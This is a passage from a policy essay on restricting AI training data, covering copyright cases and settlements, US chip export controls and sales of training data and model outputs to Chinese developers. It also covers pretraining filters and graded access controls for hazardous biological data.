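In the United Kingdom, the copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so commercial training there generally needs a license. But when Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, finding that the model did not store Getty's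 pictures.

Japan is the most permissive of the four. Since 2019 its copyright law has generally allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial training, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup ruled against Anthropic on one point, holding that fair use did not excuse downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them in a central collection. Anthropic then agreed to pay the authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

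The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each. American law sets damages between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional, as Hwang and Levine (2025) explain in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*.

| Amount | For comparison with the $1.5 billion |
|---|---|
| Minimum legal damages for the same works | About $360 million |
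| Maximum if the infringement was intentional | About $72 billion |
| The most expensive single training run to date | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

The settlement therefore cost more than any single training run, but it equaled only about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. When the company agreed to it in September 2025, $1.5 billion was about eight weeks of such spending, if spending grew fourfold over the following year. Hwang and Levine had warned that copyright penalties would bankrupt many AI developers. The settlement did not bankrupt Anthropic, though the maximum damages might have.

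The settlement also removed very little data. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files and received no license for future training, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. Under Alsup's ruling, it could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $20 a copy, replacing all 482,000 titles would cost less than $10 million, under 1 percent of the settlement. If each book has 100,000 words, the collection holds about 64 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the 15 trillion in the earlier example.

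The penalty made pirating books expensive, but developers can still buy them cheaply. This gives them a strong reason to buy their copies, which is a success for enforcement but does not slow AI. That would change if higher courts ruled that training on purchased books also requires a license. At the settlement's price per token, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $350 billion. Charging the settlement's price per work would cost far more, because most web pages are much shorter than books.

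### Training in another country

A country's copyright law usually covers only copying that takes place there, so Getty could not apply Britain's strict rule to training that had apparently happened abroad. Hwang and Levine name Japan, Singapore and Israel as countries where developers could find safer laws.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, argues that strict rules would drive AI companies out of Europe. It estimates that requiring permission for every work would cost the EU €942 billion in additional output by 2035, compared with the present opt-out rule. The estimate assumes that such a rule would substantially slow AI development in Europe. Even for someone who wants slower AI, the rule would fail if the companies moved, because Europe would bear the economic loss while the best models arrived on schedule.

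The AI Act's duties apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. But when the training took place in a data center on another continent, European regulators have to work out what happened there from a coarse summary that the developer wrote itself.

Some governments may also have little interest in enforcing their own rules. China's 2023 guidelines require developers of public AI services to respect intellectual property in their training data, but exempt models for industry and research. The Chinese company DeepSeek named Anna's Archive, a pirate library, as a source for one of its models. Hwang and Levine infer that the authorities care more about what models output than about copyright.

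### Where enforcement is realistic

An inspector can check a limit on chips by visiting a data center and counting them. To check a restriction on data, the inspector would have to show that certain files are absent from every drive and from the records of every training run, and a developer that wanted to cheat could keep the files somewhere else.

Leaks also undermine data restrictions more than chip controls, because anyone can copy a leaked dataset but not a smuggled chip. A rule that works 99 percent of the time may therefore achieve almost nothing for data, even though it still achieves most of its purpose for chips.

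Whether a restriction can be enforced depends heavily on how many organizations hold the dataset. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. With three holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 percent a year. With 100 holders, it is 63 percent. If people have already downloaded a corpus 100,000 times, it is too late to restrict access to it.

The data also has to be unpublished, so that crawlers can't reach it and a developer can't claim its model learned the contents from another website. Canaries, or planted strings, work better in unpublished data because any that turn up in an outsider's model can only have come from a holder or a leak.

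The third condition is that the holder can trace each transfer. A vendor of expert-made tasks can write two equivalent wordings for each of 20 tasks and give every buyer a different combination. There are more than a million combinations, so the vendor can tell which buyer a leaked copy came from, unless someone has rewritten the tasks. The holder can also keep the files on its own servers and let developers train there, as Ukraine does with its drone footage.

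Privately commissioned tasks, hospital records and factory logs can meet all three conditions. The ban on selling expert-made data abroad is therefore much easier to enforce than the broad licensing duty, which would have to cover text already stored on countless drives. But even a holder that keeps its files secure must monitor the models trained on them, because once such a model is on sale, a rival can collect its answers and train on those, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude.

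## Denying data to foreign rivals compared with denying them chips

Expert-made data is easier to control than anything on the open web, so a government that wants to slow a foreign rival might try to stop sales of that data to the rival's companies. This would resemble the American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. After four years of chip controls, China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind. Chinese developers have made up for part of the shortage by renting chips abroad, buying American training data and training their models on the answers of American models. In 2026 the US government acted against the chip rentals and American AI companies acted against the copying of their models, but the data trade remains almost unregulated.

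### Chip rules and rented chips

The United States has required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, it extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and required licenses to send such equipment to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm ST&R. Since 2023, it has also required licenses for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

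These rules covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in another country. In April 2025 the US restricted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance then moved more of their training to leased data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by TechSpot and Techzine.

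American policy was also inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that this left it unclear whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without the necessary licenses. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed another control and began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. On May 31, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need licenses wherever they are, but did not require existing data centers to stop operating.

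A rule on remote use took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

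That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. At a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, they would need more than nine years to train the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The threshold is therefore high enough for small projects but too low for training a leading model. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

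### China's computing power

The controls have clearly limited China's hardware. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the country's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, Huawei's chip sales and the dates when buildings began operating. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

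The national gap is also large. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million much faster ones. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

China seems to have enough data-center buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States. China's immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

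But China has enough chips to train a large model. Running at a fifth of its peak speed, the whole Horinger site could train the trillion-parameter model in about a month. Many customers share the site, though, and each company also needs chips to run experiments, generate synthetic data and serve its users. A company with barely enough chips for a final training run would have few left for the experiments needed to decide what to train.

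### Slower releases

The clearest estimate of delay concerns the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major model every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

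Doubling the time between releases would be a serious setback. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would make two releases in two years instead of four and end up a year behind where it would have been. If it used the extra time to make each release better, it would lose less. The company also has reason to emphasize the damage to some audiences and play it down to others. Its expectation is also based on a complete loss of access, which may not happen.

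Moonshot's next release will be a poor test, and the one after it will be more informative. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at the usual pace a successor would follow around January 2027, before the 90 days run out.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones are rough. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put the gap at three to six months and shrinking. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones by the end of that year. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. None of these estimates isolates the effect of the controls.

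### Whether the controls backfired

One argument against chip controls is that they failed to hold Chinese models back and gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that, a year later, Huawei had so many customers at home that it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that some Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a license, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia.

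The DeepSeek order shows that Huawei has gained a lot of demand for its chips but can supply few of them. By Epoch AI's figures, 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly Horinger's entire operating capacity. Those 160,000 chips would also be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The controls probably won customers for Huawei. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that Chinese developers preferred Western chips when they could get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips was buggy and poorly documented. But Huawei has depended heavily on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026.

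Domestic production has replaced only a small part of what China might have bought. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. The argument that controls encourage Chinese self-sufficiency may look stronger after 2030, when Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to compensate for its less advanced manufacturing. So far, the controls have probably deprived China of much more computing power than they have encouraged it to create.

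### What data vendors sell

Chinese developers can buy post-training data from American vendors such as Surge AI, Mercor and AfterQuery, and this data may partly make up for having fewer chips. Surge AI draws on more than a million labelers and specialists, according to Contrary Research. The data includes worked solutions and graded answers. Increasingly, vendors also build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices a job.

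An environment for accounting might contain an invented company's ledgers, emails and spreadsheet software. The model might have to find out why the quarterly figures do not add up. A verifier, which can be a program or a detailed marking guide, checks the answer. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how Mercor built a set of such simulated firms. Mercor recruited 256 professionals, including bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days on the work. At $200 an hour for an eight-hour day, their time would cost between $2 million and $4 million.

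Each time developers train a model, they find out what it still can't do and order more tasks to fill the gap. Dagher argues that these repeat orders have concentrated know-how in a few vendors. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market. Developers also pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to an environment, which suggests that they expect it to give them an advantage.

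The best public figure on what this data adds comes from Mercor, a data vendor, which used 1,928 expert tasks to post-train a version of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the model's first-attempt completion rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent.

That is a large gain from a small dataset, which would cost about $1.9 million at the earlier assumption of $1,000 per task. But Mercor chose both sets of tasks and sells this kind of data, so the result is probably close to the best case. A fairer test would compare the expert tasks with an equal number of synthetic ones and measure performance on work that Mercor did not design.

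### Sales to Chinese developers

Forbes reported on August 5, 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. The figure is uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it came from two entrepreneurs in the industry and was based on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data labeling, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments.

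In November the publication ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese developers, including Mercor, Surge AI and AfterQuery. According to EconoTimes, the evidence varied by company. The most specific finding was that Mercor appeared to have sold Alibaba software engineering environments. The research firm SemiAnalysis had already written in January that Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving two of their models, but it did not publish a measurement of the improvement.

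The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients, including Chinese developers. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticized its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's Russian news report *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

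### A proposal to stop the sales

Dagher argues that the US government could end this trade without a new act of Congress. In February 2024, President Biden declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act over foreign adversaries' access to Americans' personal data. The Justice Department wrote rules that prohibit or restrict bulk sales of such data to China. The rules cover only personal data, so they exclude most of what AI data vendors make. Dagher proposes a new executive order and rule to cover "AI development services", such as building environments or writing out expert reasoning.

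Vendors would not be allowed to sell to Chinese developers on a government list. They would have to establish who owned every other customer and what it would use the data to train, and they would be liable for ignoring obvious warning signs. Under existing whistleblower law, people who reported violations could receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties. Each large vendor has tens of thousands of contractors, so many people might notice a forbidden project.

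Dagher expects such a rule to work mainly because data vendors have only a few well-known customers. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has millions, so checking who they all are is much harder.

However, to avoid free-speech problems and conflict with a law that protects trade in "informational materials", Dagher would regulate data made to a customer's specification and exempt datasets available to the general public. Forbes describes a third kind, standardized datasets that a vendor offers to several buyers, which fits neither category clearly. If the rule exempted these, Chinese developers would lose custom work but could still buy ready-made environments, while covering them might make the rule easier to challenge in court.

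### Objections to a ban on data sales

Chinese developers could turn to domestic vendors. Dagher thinks they would be poor replacements, citing a researcher who visited Chinese AI companies in the spring of 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. But the industry has grown quickly since then. In September one Chinese vendor, UniPat, was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts Chinese vendors half a year to a year behind their American counterparts.

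Alibaba and ByteDance also recruit professionals directly. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that their platforms pay 100 to 500 yuan per task (about $15 to $75), and that in June the Chinese government called for experts to do more of this work.

Lack of money is unlikely to stop Chinese developers from getting training data. Huxiu reports a price of about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing an office task. Chinese developers could buy around 340,000 such records with the $500 million they reportedly spend in America. Good data is harder to get, and Huxiu describes developers blacklisting vendors after finding their data in disarray. A flawed verifier can train a model to produce wrong answers that pass the check, so a developer may do better with no new data than with bad data.

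If the quality of Chinese vendors' work lags by the same six to twelve months as their business, a ban might set Chinese developers back by up to that long in the skills they now buy from America. The setback would be shorter where developers could make good tasks themselves. A ban would also send their spending to Chinese vendors, much as the chip controls sent customers to Huawei. Those vendors would have it easier than Huawei, because China has plenty of accountants and engineers but can't yet make the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But building environments also takes computing power. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on running AI models than on its employees.

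A government that banned sales would also have to make vendors protect their files from theft. Attackers breached Mercor in March 2026, and Huxiu puts the stolen data at four terabytes. Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by July, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). Still, a thief would get only the stolen environments, not the tasks the vendor writes afterwards, so occasional leaks would weaken a ban without making it useless.

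A ban would also cost American vendors revenue, but probably not enough to threaten the industry. By June, Mercor alone had revenue of $2 billion a year at its current rate, about four times the whole reported Chinese market. A small vendor with mostly Chinese customers would lose a larger share of its revenue. China could also retaliate. Dagher reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about restricting exports of their training data.

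### Limits on distillation

Chinese developers can also get training data from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this lawfully with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic try to stop competitors from doing it with theirs. These limits are also a data restriction, since competitors would use the outputs as training data.

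American companies and officials allege that the practice is widespread. Anthropic claims that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as describing an internal platform for "large scale distillation against US models". He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, and no Chinese developer has publicly answered the allegations in detail.

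The US government has so far done less about distillation than about chips. According to Dagher, Congress has stepped up its investigations of American companies that use Chinese AI, and the White House has considered banning businesses from using Chinese models. Neither measure would directly stop anyone from collecting a model's answers. The November chip rule does not cover outputs, and it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's export controls on some models' weights, or parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic provide the actual barriers by detecting and blocking suspected distillation.

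Those barriers seem to be having an effect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The same person expected the new chip rule to delay the launch until early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies affected.

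Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match the performance of models three or four times as large. If so, Z.ai may lose less capability than the delay to its flagship suggests.

No public study measures how much capability a model gains through distillation. Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which is enough to matter. At 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 13 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the post-training data for Olmo 3. But that total doesn't show what MiniMax's model learned from them.

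The Center for a New American Security, as cited by Dagher, argues that distillation saves Chinese developers computing power. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, a model that succeeded once in a million attempts used about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per solution. A developer that gets the solution from a stronger model needs only one answer. The saving is greatest on problems that the stronger model can solve but the weaker one almost never can, and it disappears on problems both solve easily.

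Researchers could measure how much distillation adds by post-training two copies of the same model with equal computing power. One copy would learn partly from a stronger model's answers, and the other only from its own tasks and attempts. Researchers would then compare the two copies' scores on new problems. Anthropic or OpenAI could run this experiment on an open Chinese model, using one of their own systems as the stronger model.

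### Comparing the three restrictions

| | Advanced chips | Expert-made data | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Satellites reveal large data centers, but not who uses the chips inside | A vendor can identify its customers; outsiders can't easily trace the files | The company that runs the model sees every request, but may not know who is behind it |
| Suppliers | Nvidia dominates, and relies on a few manufacturers | Four American companies have over 75% of the market | A few American companies have the strongest models |
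| Substitutes | Huawei's chips, with under 4% of Nvidia's output in computing power in 2026 | Chinese vendors, directly recruited professionals and tasks a program can check | Weaker models, expert-made data and more reinforcement learning |
| Likely delay | Six months or more per major release, on Moonshot's expectation | Not measured; perhaps up to 6 to 12 months in the skills affected | Not measured; part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date |

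Chip controls have the strongest record because substitutes for the chips are scarce and slow to develop. Expert-made data also has few suppliers, but a determined competitor could probably build a good data vendor much faster than a leading chip factory. Blocking distillation requires no new law, but it depends on telling a few suspicious customers apart from millions of ordinary ones.

The restrictions probably work better together than separately. A Chinese developer that can't buy expert tasks or learn from American models' answers has to generate more of its own training data, which requires chips. A developer short of chips, in turn, has more need of data that others have already made. Z.ai's recent delays can't show how much either restriction would have slowed it on its own, because it lost access to model outputs just before the new rule threatened its supply of chips.

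None of the three would slow the frontier itself, because American companies would keep their chips, their data vendors and their own models.

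## Withholding narrow categories of hazardous data

A data restriction can also aim to keep AI models from gaining one dangerous ability without slowing general progress. Biology is the main case, because a model that knows a lot about viruses could help someone develop a vaccine or cause a pandemic. Such a restriction works if models stay weak in the hazardous subject and lose little elsewhere, so any delay to the best models counts as a drawback. Experiments with fairly small models have come close to this result by removing a subject from the pre-training data. The effect lasts only while the missing data remains hard to get, so some researchers also want to control access to the data.

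### Filtering text before pre-training

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen users' questions and the model's answers, but people who download a model can remove such safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be safer to release if it had never learned about a hazardous subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had up to three steps.

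1. A language model drew up a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents related to hazardous biology.
2. A program searched every training document for those keywords and kept any document with fewer than two of them.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

For most of the training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8.4 percent of the total. In the short final stage, they compared the keyword search alone, which removed 9.4 percent of documents, with the full procedure, which removed 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

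O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no apparent decline in ability outside biology, which is consistent with the earlier scaling-law estimate that removing 8 percent of a very large corpus barely changes average loss.

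The effect of filtering also lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to the hazardous subject. Developers can instead suppress knowledge after pre-training, but a few hundred steps of additional training usually undo such safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still a modest amount of training, but they expect an attacker to find it harder to get good data than to train for longer. Even the harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

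These models were much weaker than the leading ones. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions. Multiple-choice tests also measure knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to carry out a biological attack.

### More precise filters and larger models

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it can miss short hazardous passages in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from fragments quoted in English pages. They therefore trained a classifier to remove individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

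For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. By contrast, the developer in the earlier example could make up for losing half of all its text with about 30 percent more compute, even without repeating any text. Filtering did more damage because it removed most of the text on one subject instead of a share of the text on every subject.

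Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. If that trend continues, a developer couldn't easily overcome a filter by training a larger model on the same filtered text. But Rathi and Radford didn't test any models close to the size of the leading ones.

A developer can also train a model to do worse on a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as it would have needed after filtering alone.

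The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts from a small part of its training data to answer a specialist question, but can produce abusive text without them. Computer security is also a difficult case, because much of the knowledge needed to attack a system is also needed to defend it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the effect of filtering on such overlapping skills as an open question.

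### Viruses left out of biological models

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, built with Stanford University and other partners. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the developers trained Evo 2 on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. They released its parameters, code and training data openly.

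Evo's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants), but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, quotes their aim to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

The developers then tested how well Evo 2 predicted the sequences of human viruses and the effects of mutations on them. It did much worse on these viruses than on other kinds of organism. Jassi Pannu, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security who worked on the exclusion, calls its performance "effectively random" in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. However, the team did not train a second version of Evo 2 on data that included the viruses, so some of the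 gap could arise because these viruses are harder to predict.

Two other projects made that comparison. The company EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 with and without viral data, and the version without it did noticeably worse on viral tests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models at several sizes. Leaving out viral proteins reduced performance on viruses, generally by more in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Researchers have since restored some of the missing ability by giving finished models the kind of data their developers had left out.

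### Graded access to biological data

Filtering is of limited use if anyone can download what the developer removed. Several researchers have therefore proposed controlling access to the most hazardous data before it reaches AI developers. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a short article in *Science*, outlines the plan, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. Most of the researchers work at universities, including Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford. More than 100 scientists had already endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

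The plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users need an account, and the provider logs what they do |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | The provider also verifies who users are |
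| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | The provider must also approve the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Altered human viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Users also undergo screening in advance |

Pannu, who co-wrote the plan, guesses that about 99 percent of biological data would remain open and that the top two levels would affect at most a few dozen laboratories. Nobody keeps a register of such data, and private laboratories are especially hard to count.

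For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the system. Health researchers already use similar systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that these systems do not yet handle large AI training runs, and they want Congress to pay for one that does.

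An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply only to new data and would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The plan includes these protections because access controls have gone wrong before. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of the decisions are arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

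Delay would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay that otherwise praises the plan, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine developers were using new data on it before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen into the plan's upper levels. Under the plan, a panel would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in early 2020 it would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Restrictions could instead lift automatically when a new human disease appears, and the panel could restore them later. That would favor public health over security in uncertain cases, when the stakes for both are highest.

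Other proposals present controlled access as a way to share more data. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) notes that American biological data sits in separate collections that don't work together, and proposes a federal system to connect them and manage access. A scientist who now has to ask ten laboratories for their files might find one well-run secure system easier to use, even with its access checks.

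### Government action up to December 2026

No American law requires this kind of graded access. Testifying to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up a framework for biological data controls. The office issued a policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026, but it mainly bars federal funding for certain dangerous experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

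Another White House policy, issued on November 5, applies at a later stage, when scientists order synthetic DNA. It requires those with federal funding for biological research to buy only from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. This could stop some people from turning a dangerous design into a physical virus, but the policy places no general duty on the developers of the models that produce such designs.

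Some policy instead aims to make biological data more available. One Senate bill would direct the government's standards agency to help prepare certain biological datasets for AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* states that the United States has failed to provide high-quality data in a usable form. In principle, a government could follow this advice for most data and still restrict the top levels, but agencies that want to publish more will have less reason to look for exceptions.

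For now, developers decide for themselves what to leave out. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance and must make their "best guess". Outsiders can't easily check the results, because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered. Hausenloy and colleagues propose compulsory filtering, which would need a common definition of hazardous data and a way to inspect the filters.

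### Why this data is easier to control

The data in the upper levels meets more of the conditions for control than web text does. Raw genetic sequences are cheap and plentiful, and one public archive holds more than 40 petabytes of them. But researchers can learn little about how a virus behaves from its sequence alone. They need laboratory experiments, which require money, equipment and specialists. Few laboratories do this work on the most dangerous viruses, and Pannu thinks they probably already limit access to their results. Such experimental data is a unique source in the sense used earlier.

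Even a few dozen holders may be too many if each keeps its own files. At the 1 percent annual risk per holder assumed earlier, 24 laboratories would have about a 21 percent chance of at least one leak a year. Moving the files into two or three well-guarded systems would lower that chance, but a breach of one could expose the data of many laboratories.

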